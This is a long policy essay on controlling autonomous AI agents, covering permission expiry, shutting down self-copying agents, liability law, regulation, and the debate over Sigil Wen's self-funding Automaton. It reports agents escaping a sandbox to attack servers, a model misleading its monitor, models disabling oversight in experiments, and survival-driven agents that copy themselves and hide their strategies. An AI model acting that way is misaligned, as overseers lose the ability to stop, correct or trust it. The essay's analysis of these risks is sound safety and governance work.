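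Shorter permission periods are safer but need more renewals. Someone would have to renew a 15-minute permission 96 times a day, so software would have to do it, and the agent could then continue for months with nobody watching. The firm can set the software to renew the permission only if the monitor is working and a named employee has checked on the agent in the past day. As with a spending limit, the agent needs some warning before its permission expires so that it doesn't leave a job half finished.

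In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 essay for The Atlantic, Harvard law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain worried about agents that keep operating after their owners have forgotten them. He compared them to abandoned satellites that can collide with working ones. He suggested a standard by which agents would wind down after a set number of actions, length of time or amount of impact, depending on their purpose. Agents designed to last forever or to have large effects could get more scrutiny.

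An agent's running time and actions are easy to count, but its impact is much harder to measure. An agent can open 10,000 pages without bothering anyone, or harm a murder investigation by submitting one form. The company that hosts the agent or issues its credentials should keep the count, because an agent that can edit its own files could reset a counter stored there. Even then, Zittrain's proposal mainly addresses agents that their operators neglect. An operator who wants an agent to run forever can build one without a limit, unless hosts or websites refuse to deal with it.

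### Undoing the harm and telling people

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its long-running model had made, but several people had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries on the benchmark cited the model's method. One of those entries came from a test of Claude Opus 4.7, so one company's agent had learned from another company's leak. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained customers' medical records instead of a useful research result.

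The firm should therefore plan a repair for each kind of action before release. It can restore a deleted file from a backup and cancel an order. If the agent leaks a password, the firm can change it so that the leaked copy is useless. If the agent makes a false statement, the firm can publish a correction and contact the people who received the original. The record is essential for these repairs because the firm can't withdraw a false quote request without knowing which installer received it and under what name.

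Affected people should hear about an incident early, even if the investigation is unfinished. In July, Anthropic published its findings within a week, and it later blamed its mistaken explanation partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. After discovering the false tip, it waited nine days and completed a technical review before telling the police. Anthropic could have avoided both the mistake and the delay by reporting the facts first and explaining them later. On September 28, the police could have discarded the tip knowing only its text, when it arrived and that a model had written it.

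### Agents that nobody can switch off

The methods described so far work only if someone is able to use them. A self-funding agent at level 4 of Qu and colleagues' scale would run as many copies on different companies' machines, so ending one process would leave the others running. A command to stop would work only if the agent chose to obey it. If the agent holds its own signing keys and cryptocurrency, no issuer can revoke the keys and no bank can freeze the money. The agent could also delete any expiry date from its code.

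Even such an agent would need services from outside companies. These companies have considerable power over it, though each can address only part of the problem.

A host can shut down the copies on its own machines. To see how much this helps, let b be the number of new copies that each copy starts per day and D the average number of days before someone shuts a copy down. Each copy then produces

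R = b × D

new copies in its lifetime. If R is above 1, the number of copies grows, and if it is below 1, they gradually die out. Suppose each copy earns enough to start another every 20 days, so b is 0.05. If hosts take 30 days to find and remove a copy, R is 1.5 and the agent spreads. If they take 10 days, R is 0.5 and it dies out, although the hosts never remove all the copies at once.

But even if most hosts respond promptly, one slow host can undo their work. If one copy in ten runs on a host that takes a year to respond, D rises from 10 days to about 45 and R to about 2.3. Hosts can also reduce b, for example by checking who is renting a server before supplying it. The real figures would change as the agent adapted, so the formula is only a rough guide to which measures matter.

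Payment companies could make it harder for the agent to pay for new copies. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, and exchanges can refuse to convert an agent's cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Neither measure would prevent the agent from paying in Bitcoin if the host accepts it. Marketplaces that hire agents for online work could also withhold payment, which would cut off the income that keeps the agent running.

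Model providers may have the most direct power. Copies of an agent on a hundred hosts may all rent the same company's model, and that company could disable them together if it could tell that their accounts belonged to one agent. The agent could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but it would have to pay for a server powerful enough to run it or settle for a smaller, less capable model. Higher costs would slow its copying, which would again reduce b.

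These companies also need to avoid shutting down innocent customers. A server sending thousands of requests may be running a runaway agent or a legitimate price-comparison business. The host should contact the customer first if it can, and give people who lose service by mistake a quick way to appeal. When it shuts down a copy of the agent, it should keep the server's files, because there is no operator to ask and the files may contain the only list of people the agent has harmed.

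## Legal responsibility and official rules

Guardrails make harm less likely, but somebody still has to pay when it happens. Suppose the heat-pump agent copies prices from an installer's website, although the site's terms forbid automated copying. It finds a homeowner's spreadsheet of heating costs, which anyone can edit, and deletes two years of readings while trying to tidy it. It then signs the firm up for a 12-month data subscription costing $3,000, six times the balance on its card.

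Nobody can sue the agent, because the law treats it as software, not a person. The installer, the homeowner and the data seller have to bring claims against the people and companies involved with it. Few courts have ruled on cases like these, and the law differs between countries.

### Operator, developer, user and host

The operator, here the heat-pump firm, is most likely to pay. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that lets software form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The prepaid card would block the $3,000 payment but wouldn't cancel the debt. The firm could argue that the agent had no authority to spend so much, and it would have a much better case if the seller had received a delegation credential with a $200 limit.

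The installer could sue for breach of contract if it can show that the firm accepted the website's terms. It might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. PYMNTS (2026) reported that judges are applying this law and a California privacy statute to agents that act for a user, although both laws are decades older than the agents. The preliminary order against Perplexity showed that a customer's permission may not be enough if the website objects.

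The homeowner would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the firm took less care than a reasonable operator would have and that this caused the loss. The firm's test results, approval rules and logs would be important evidence for both sides. If the agent could edit outside files even though its task didn't require it, the firm would look careless.

The company that built the agent may have to share the cost if its design contributed to the harm, for instance if the agent overwrites files without keeping a copy. The company that trained the underlying model is less directly connected to the harm because it didn't choose the agent's tools. It would be more exposed to liability if the model had failed to follow a clear instruction to leave other people's files alone.

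The user is sometimes a different person from the operator. An employee who typed the request would rarely pay damages, since employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. A consumer who rents an agent and tells it to do something harmful has no employer to pay instead.

The hosting company usually faces the least legal risk. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content stored by a customer if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. The rule gives less guidance on rented servers that attack other computers.

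### California and the autonomy defence

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger who had received wrong information about a discount from the airline's website chatbot. The tribunal rejected an argument similar to one a defendant might make about an autonomous agent, that the agent acted on its own.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule therefore covers the model developer, the company that built the agent and the firm that ran it.

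The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The homeowner would still have to prove negligence. The defendant might reply that nobody could have expected a market-research agent to edit a stranger's spreadsheet, but each incident that AI companies publish makes that harder to argue.

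### Defective software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) helps the homeowner more, because it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability to keep learning after release. The directive applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after December 8, 2026, so it won't cover most agents already in use.

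The directive also covers only some kinds of damage. The homeowner could claim for the lost readings because it includes the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. If the spreadsheet had belonged to an installer's business, the installer would need another legal route. So would a competitor that the agent had libelled. Companies can't claim under the directive at all.

The heat-pump firm could count as the manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Giving a rented research assistant a payment card and posting rights might count as a substantial modification if its maker hadn't foreseen that use and the change increased the risk. The model developer could also be liable if the model was a defective component, and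 the homeowner could then claim the full amount from either company.

Several of the directive's rules bear directly on how an operator runs an agent:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective. A firm that kept no logs would have little to answer with.
- A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The defendant can try to rebut this.
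- Liability doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed. If a planted instruction caused the damage and the agent was defective, the manufacturer can't reduce the homeowner's compensation by blaming the attacker.
- A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be hard to argue about prompt injection, which researchers have described for years.
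- A contract can't take away the injured person's rights, although it can settle how two companies divide the bill.

The directive excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's agent may not be covered, even though some of the least supervised agents come from hobbyists. The three-year period for bringing a claim starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, who is liable. This helps someone who needs a year to trace an anonymous agent, but the right to compensation normally expires after 10 years.

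### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates agents as AI systems, without a separate category for them, and its strictest duties depend on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes market reports normally isn't. High-risk systems need testing, automatic logs and human oversight, including a way to stop them. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

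Other parts of the Act matter sooner to the heat-pump firm. People generally have a right to know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, which would include installers emailed by the firm's agent. The firm may also have to label its report as AI-generated if the report informs the public about a matter of public interest. It can avoid the label if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so the approval gate on publication also helps here by providing for that review.

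### Hacking without a human hacker

Criminal law is harder to apply to agents because it usually depends on what somebody intended. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned at a hearing on September 30 that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. OpenAI had told its agents to attack practice systems, but nobody appears to have wanted them to enter Hugging Face's servers, so a prosecutor might have had nobody to charge.

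Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded with a bill that would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Under that standard, a court could ask why OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert in June.

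Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. This would help victims, who rarely know which precautions a developer skipped. It would also make developers pay for some mistakes they couldn't prevent, such as an operator connecting an agent to a bank account with no spending limit. Developers might then refuse to serve small customers. The case for strict liability is strongest for incidents during a developer's own tests, because no customer made any of the choices.

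Other American proposals deal with different parts of the problem:

- The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, as Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* explains. This would bring US law closer to the EU directive.
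- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to build the technical means to do so and report incidents.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).
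- Senators also debated a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported on the talks in September.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act deals most directly with agents that act for consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill was formally introduced on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. In a summary of the June draft, Warner (2026) proposed a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Independent bodies would vet the suppliers, and each agent would be linked to its human operator's identity, CyberScoop reported.

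The draft would also give agents more access. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that a platform could block an agent only if it was unregistered, it repeatedly enabled malicious activity or its user had withdrawn consent. Honest agents would therefore be less likely to lose access by identifying themselves. A supplier would also owe its users a duty of loyalty that no contract could waive, and its agent could pass authority to another agent only with the user's specific consent.

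### Official guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends many of the guardrails described earlier and adds some practical rules. People shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The operator should require approval for irreversible actions and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. It should also track how often approvers overrule the agent and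 how quickly they respond, which could reveal approval fatigue before it causes an accident.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might apply this. Dayos, a business software company, scored its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would cause, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests alone, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposals. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

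IMDA also advises against using unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. By that standard, the heat-pump firm shouldn't give its card to an unmodified OpenClaw agent.

The main US guidance after the summer's incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (the NSA and CISA). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit operators. They include limiting agents to approved network addresses, restricting how models can copy themselves, and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Companies should also verify that an agent is contained before restarting it, which OpenAI failed to do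 properly in July.

The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This excludes successful prompt injections, because the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. The definition makes sense for studying how models misbehave unprompted, but the heat-pump firm needs a plan for both control incidents and prompt injections, since 40 false requests harm an installer equally in either case.

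NIST has also been working on agents' identities. In January, it asked for public comments on securing agents (Federal Register, 2026), and in February it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as adapting existing login standards so that people can use logs to trace an action to the person who delegated it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued this work in October. Data protection regulators in France, the UK and Spain have also published commentary on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

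The table compares these texts. A dash means that the measure isn't among a text's main requirements.

| Text | Limits on action | Identity | Human checkpoints | Testing | Logs | Stop mechanism | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Yes | — | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST's concept paper | Yes | Yes | — | — | Yes | — | No |
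| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Yes | Yes | User's consent | Outside vetting | Yes | User can withdraw permission | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | — | — | — | — | Incident reports | Yes | Bill |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | — | Yes | — | — | Monitoring | Yes | Bill |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk controls | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From December 2027 |
| California's AB 316 | — | — | — | — | — | — | Since January 2026 |
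| EU product liability directive | — | — | — | — | — | — | For products after December 8, 2026 |

The two liability laws in the table bind companies but let them choose their own precautions, while the texts with the longest lists of precautions are voluntary. A judge deciding whether the heat-pump firm took reasonable care may still compare its conduct with published guidance, and having ignored official advice could make the firm's conduct harder to defend.

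### Voluntary promises and the advantage of size

On September 29, 2026, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called them "morally binding". According to Roll Call, the document calls for "layers of controls and audits" within companies. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors. The accord may make the models behind agents safer, but it places no duties on a firm that rents one. At a hearing the day after the signing, Senator Andy Kim argued that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

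Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal duties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. The duties would apply to frontier labs, so they would affect agents mainly through the models available to operators. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

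The criticism has some merit because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If assessments and audits cost $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. A rule that covers only the most powerful models spares most small companies, but it may still deter a new competitor from building such a model. For agents, lawmakers could reduce the burden by basing duties on what an agent can do. An agent that only reads public pages needs much less checking than one that moves customers' money, no matter who built them.

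### When the operator can't pay or can't be found

A court judgment is worth little if the operator has no money. Suppose a student's agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $50,000 worth of damage, and the student owns $2,000. If p is the chance of harm, H its size and A the operator's assets, the most the student can expect to lose is

p × min(H, A) = 0.02 × $2,000 = $40 a year

while strangers face an expected loss of $1,000 a year, nearly all of which nobody will compensate. A $300 safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth buying for society but not for the student. If the victims can't find the operator, A is effectively zero.

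Liability insurance would change the calculation. An insurer that expected to pay out $1,000 a year would charge at least that much, and could charge less to operators who installed the safeguard. But insurers need to estimate how often agents fail, which is hard because failure rates in recent tests have been changing. They also risk many losses at once, because one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of agents on the same day. Insurance is a poor fit for abandoned agents, because cover ends when somebody stops paying for it.

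With a **bond**, another company promises to pay victims up to a fixed amount and then recovers the money from the operator. That company has good reason to find out who the operator is before it signs.

With a **deposit**, the operator locks money away in advance, so victims can receive something even if nobody finds the operator. A hosting company could require one before renting a server to an unidentified customer, and a self-funding agent could pay it with its own money. Someone independent would have to hold the deposit and judge claims. The deposit may also be far too small. If it is $10,000 and the agent causes $500 of damage to each of 100 people, each victim gets $100. A larger deposit would protect victims better but exclude honest operators with little money, and an agent could still look for a host that didn't require one.

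Under the EU directive, member states may compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist, or when the directive makes nobody liable. A levy on companies that host agents or supply their models could fund such a scheme, though careful companies would then help pay for harm caused by careless ones.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

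Companies are already legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, although they have no mind. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status, "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents can point to the self-funding agent. If it were a legal person, a victim could sue it directly and collect from its wallet without tracing whoever started it, and a data seller would know who its contract was with. Others want to give AI systems economic rights because doing so might make the systems safer to live alongside.

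Opponents of legal personality for agents worry that it would mostly protect operators. Someone could put $100 in an agent's wallet, send it to do something risky and leave the victims to sue the agent. People already misuse shell companies this way, but a company normally has directors a court can question, fine or ban. An agent without an operator has no directors, and it could copy itself and move its money before a judge ruled.

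Lawmakers could require each agent to have a large deposit and a registered human guarantor before it became a legal person. The deposit would give victims money to claim and the guarantor would give them somebody to sue, but lawmakers could require both without making the agent a legal person.

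## Whether agents without human control should be released at all

On February 17, 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton, an agent he had designed to earn enough to cover its running costs, improve its own code and copy itself with no person in charge. Wen expected AI systems to outnumber people online and called the result "Web 4.0". Two days later, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, replied "Bro, this is wrong" on the social network X.

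### How the Automaton works

Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own guide, describes how a person starts an agent by giving it a name, its creator's address and a first instruction, called the genesis prompt. The software then creates an Ethereum wallet for the agent, obtains a key for Conway's cloud service and starts the usual loop of model queries and tool calls. The agent can run commands on a Linux machine, register web domains and send cryptocurrency. Conway's cloud service rents it servers and access to leading companies' models for stablecoins, and doesn't require a human account.

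The agent's balance determines how it runs. With plenty of credit, it uses a leading model. When credit runs low, the software switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. If the balance falls further, the agent uses as little computing as possible while it looks for "any path to revenue". It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can start a copy on another machine, with its own wallet and genesis prompt, and the copy has to support itself too.

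Conway Research built in several limits:

- Three ranked laws apply to every copy. The agent must never harm anyone, even to survive. It must earn money only through honest work. It must not deceive people, though it owes strangers no obedience.
- The agent may not edit certain protected files, including the one that contains these laws.
- A rate limit restricts how often the agent can modify itself.
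- The software logs every modification, and the creator has the right to inspect the log.

Only the stop at a zero balance is clearly a hard limit, because the computing provider can refuse to supply more. The three laws are soft limits even if nobody can edit them, because they work only if the model follows them. The file protection and the log are only as strong as the software that enforces them, and this agent can run commands and rewrite its own source code. The three creator commands listed in the guide show the agent's status, display its logs and add money. None stops the agent, though a creator who controls the machine can end the process.

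The survival rules also give an agent a reason to break the laws. That reason is strongest when its money is nearly gone, and by then the software has moved it to a cheaper model. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, smaller models were the most likely to obey instructions planted in web pages. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) warns that an agent whose goal is survival may put staying alive ahead of finishing its tasks.

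### What happened to the agents

In a February 19 interview, Wen said that thousands of automatons were checking for new versions of the software and deciding whether to upgrade, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked.

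At that point, Wen was using his credit cards to cover part of the cost of running agents he had designed to pay for themselves. Those agents were at level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale, where a sponsor can end the run by withdrawing support.

vmxd, in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, examined a project with the same pitch as the Automaton. In 14 days, the agent completed 276 goals, spent $39 and earned nothing. Each goal cost only about 14 cents, but nobody paid for the results. vmxd considered the engineering good and the premise broken. One run can't represent thousands of agents, but other observers had similar doubts. Denis Romanovskiy, chief AI officer at the software company Softswiss, thought that weaknesses in planning, memory and tool use still kept agents from real economic independence, as Wu Shuo Blockchain reported.

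### Buterin's objection and Wen's defence

ForkLog reported that Buterin mainly objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI. Feedback distance is the time and number of steps it takes for a person's judgement to correct what a system does. If an employee of the heat-pump firm reads every weekly report, a mistake in the agent's method appears once, but it could appear 52 times if somebody checks only once a year.

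Buterin thought the main harm for now was "slop", low-quality content that solves nobody's problem. Once AI becomes truly dangerous, he argued, the same approach maximises the risk of an irreversible outcome. CryptoRank's *'This is wrong,' Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes his view that the task now is to choose the direction of AI's rapid growth, not to speed it up.

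Wen's design keeps some feedback, because customers can stop paying, and they may react faster than a manager who reads a monthly summary. But a payment reflects only what the buyer wants. Someone who orders a hundred fake reviews of a rival restaurant may be happy with the service, but the restaurant isn't part of the sale and can't correct the agent.

Buterin also rejected the claim that the Automaton was "sovereign", since it depended on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* makes the same point, that adding a wallet doesn't make a system decentralised. This objection is in tension with his worry about safety, because it is useful that two companies can cut off an agent's model. An Automaton that ran an open-weight model on scattered servers would be more sovereign and harder to stop.

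Wen doesn't seem to have answered Buterin directly. In the interview on the day of Buterin's post, Wen defended the project as a safer way to build autonomous AI because the public can watch it develop, rather than leaving the work to people behind closed doors. Open code does help outsiders find flaws, but they could read all of it without knowing what the running agents were doing. According to TBPN Digest, agents that found profitable strategies were not revealing them, and the third law includes an instruction to guard their reasoning and strategy against manipulation. The project's open licence also lets anyone copy the code and delete the laws.

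### Mitchell and colleagues' argument against full autonomy

Buterin was criticising one project. A year earlier, Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face had argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents at all. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more control a user cedes to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. A fully autonomous agent, which can write and run code beyond preset constraints, can override human control.
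3. Partly autonomous agents keep most of the benefit at less risk.
4. Therefore, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues' premise is that the risk from an AI agent rises as people cede control to it. They base this on a review of product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, and did not measure the risk. They found that greater autonomy adds to the risk for nine of the 14 values they considered, including privacy, security and truthfulness, and can help or harm the other five, such as efficiency.

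Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is a partial counterexample. Auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, so people who ceded these decisions to software would have been safer. But those people could still have interrupted the agent, so the premise is more convincing when applied to the power to stop an agent than to the power to approve each step. Mitchell and colleagues' historical example also concerns the power to say no. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

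The premise that full autonomy can override human control depends heavily on the definition of full autonomy. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" in that definition excludes ordinary coding agents in a sandbox, but it also makes the premise almost true by definition, because an agent that exceeds its constraints has already escaped somebody's control.

A regulator would also struggle to tell in advance which agents the ban covered. OpenAI's agents, for example, were only partly autonomous under this definition until they broke out of their sandbox in July. The Automaton has protected files and a rate limit, so Conway Research could also describe it as partly autonomous. A ban would work better if it depended on whether an agent's constraints hold under attack.

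In office work, partial autonomy seems to keep most of the benefit of full autonomy. Few of an agent's actions are irreversible, so approving those would take the heat-pump firm only a few minutes. Mitchell and colleagues go further and find no clear benefit in full autonomy, but that conflicts with their own analysis, in which each increase in autonomy gives the user more help.

Still, the extra help comes mostly from the agent not having to wait for approval, and an operator can let it act without waiting while keeping an off switch. Removing the switch wouldn't make the agent any faster. This is the best argument for the third premise, and it doesn't depend on how reliable the agent is.

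The three premises support a ban on release better than a ban on development. Researchers could study a fully autonomous agent in a sealed sandbox without putting outsiders at risk, but only if the sandbox held, which is hard to assume after the summer's incidents.

### Twelve arguments for human oversight

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. They describe three levels. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and lacks "responsible human oversight".

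The table applies three definitions to the same three agents: their definition, Mitchell and colleagues' definition, and one based on whether a human is in a position to intervene.

| What makes an agent fully autonomous | Coding agent in a sandbox, with its user watching | Heat-pump agent that nobody checks or expects to stop | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes and runs code beyond preset constraints | No | Only if it gets around its limits | Only if its protections fail |
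| It develops its own objectives without responsible oversight | No | No, because the firm set the task | Partly, because it chooses its work but not its need to earn |
| No human is able or expected to approve, correct or stop it | No | Yes | Yes, if its creator leaves it alone |

The heat-pump agent in the middle column could libel a competitor without meeting either of the published definitions. Agents commonly cause trouble because their operators stop paying attention, and a rule based on either definition would miss those cases.

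Several of Adewumi and colleagues' 12 arguments, such as those about job losses and social bias, apply to supervised AI as well. Their argument about changing goals bears more directly on whether to release unsupervised agents. They cite experiments in which frontier models tried to disable oversight controls after being strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Because of the nudge, the experiments don't show how often this would happen in normal use. But an agent that runs for years has many chances to drift from its original goal, and without a supervisor, nobody checks whether it has.

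The argument about hidden reasoning has become stronger since it was made. A model's stated reasoning sometimes leaves out part of what led to its answer, so a person who reads it may miss the real cause. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor that could read it. Anyone who plans to replace human supervision with an automatic monitor has to deal with this problem.

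Adewumi and colleagues also warn that attackers can plant a hidden weakness during training. In studies they cite, sometimes fewer than 50 poisoned examples made a neural network misbehave in a way the attacker chose while otherwise performing normally. They point out that an agent under such influence isn't really autonomous. If its operator has left, the attacker may be the only person controlling it.

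The evidence from incident counts is weaker. Media reports of AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to more than 600 after ChatGPT appeared. Far more people were using AI by then and journalists were paying more attention to it, so the rise doesn't show that each system had become more dangerous.

Adewumi and colleagues also reply to six counterarguments. One is that human involvement slows progress. They answer that removing it would leave people without a meaningful contribution, which won't persuade a patient who is waiting for a new drug. A more convincing reply would be that people can oversee a project without approving every step.

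Others point out that developers already have safety protocols. Adewumi and colleagues report that one Anthropic training method cut harmful outputs by 95%, but reply that such measures don't guarantee safety. The growth in the use of agents supports their argument, because a company that cuts the rate of harm by 95% and then runs 20 times as many agents causes as much harm as before.

A more philosophical counterargument draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that an autonomous being acts on moral principles instead of desires. If so, a truly autonomous AI would be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues reply that people are autonomous and still start wars. The argument also uses "autonomous" in two senses, since an agent can escape its operator's control without acting on any moral principle.

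The main weakness in their position is that they let developers decide what responsible oversight means in each case. A developer could look at a log once a month and call that responsible. Their position on timing is much firmer, since they reject any date after which full autonomy would become acceptable.

### The case for release

**Some work must be done when no supervisor is available.** A radio signal takes up to about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover can't get help from its operators before each movement. An agent that protects a small hospital's network at night may have to block an attack within seconds. In both cases, waiting for approval could cause more harm than acting without it.

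But nobody has to give up control in these cases. The rover's operators can review what it did and send new instructions the next day, and the hospital can set limits in advance and restore a connection the agent wrongly blocked. The argument is stronger for an agent that outlives its operator, such as one that maintains a public archive after the archive's founder dies. Even then, the founder could name a trustee with the power to stop the agent, as charities do.

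**Only real use shows how such agents behave.** No simulation could prove that strangers would pay for an automaton's work, but releasing one produced evidence. According to Wu Shuo Blockchain, the crypto media company Bankless made a more cautious version of this argument. Bankless favoured building the payment and wallet systems first, then testing self-sufficient agents in a controlled environment.

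An agent whose permission to run expires each day would reveal as much as an uncontrolled one about whether an agent can earn enough money to support itself. Releasing an agent that humans can't control would only add knowledge of what happens when people want to stop it and can't, and they would learn this too late to use it on that agent.

**People should be free to run their own agents.** A student who runs an agent at home shouldn't need a technology company's permission. Marro and Torr argue that users' agents can weaken dominant platforms. If only large companies could afford the required supervision, those platforms might regain much of their power.

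Buterin shares much of this concern. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported in December 2026 that he opposes a plan for one supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead in AI. He prefers open access to models, defences spread across many parties, and international oversight. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he had already argued that people must choose which technologies to develop, because profit alone won't lead to the right ones. CryptoRank noted that in 2025 he contrasted AI that works like "mecha suits for the human mind" with AI that replicates independently. Someone can therefore support open, widely available AI and still oppose the Automaton, because the freedom at stake belongs to users and an agent that answers to no user doesn't add to it.

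**Others will release such agents anyway.** The code is public, so one careful developer who holds back won't prevent their release. Buterin also expects AI to advance rapidly whatever anyone does, but he concludes that this makes the choice of direction more important.

The argument also gets the effect of one more release wrong. Suppose ten people have each released an agent, and each agent independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

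1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

and an eleventh agent raises it to about 10.5%. The new agent adds 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much risk as if it were the only one. A release could reduce the total risk if it replaced a more dangerous agent or helped people build defences, but its developer would have to show that. Publishing the code might instead make it easier for careless people to release their own.

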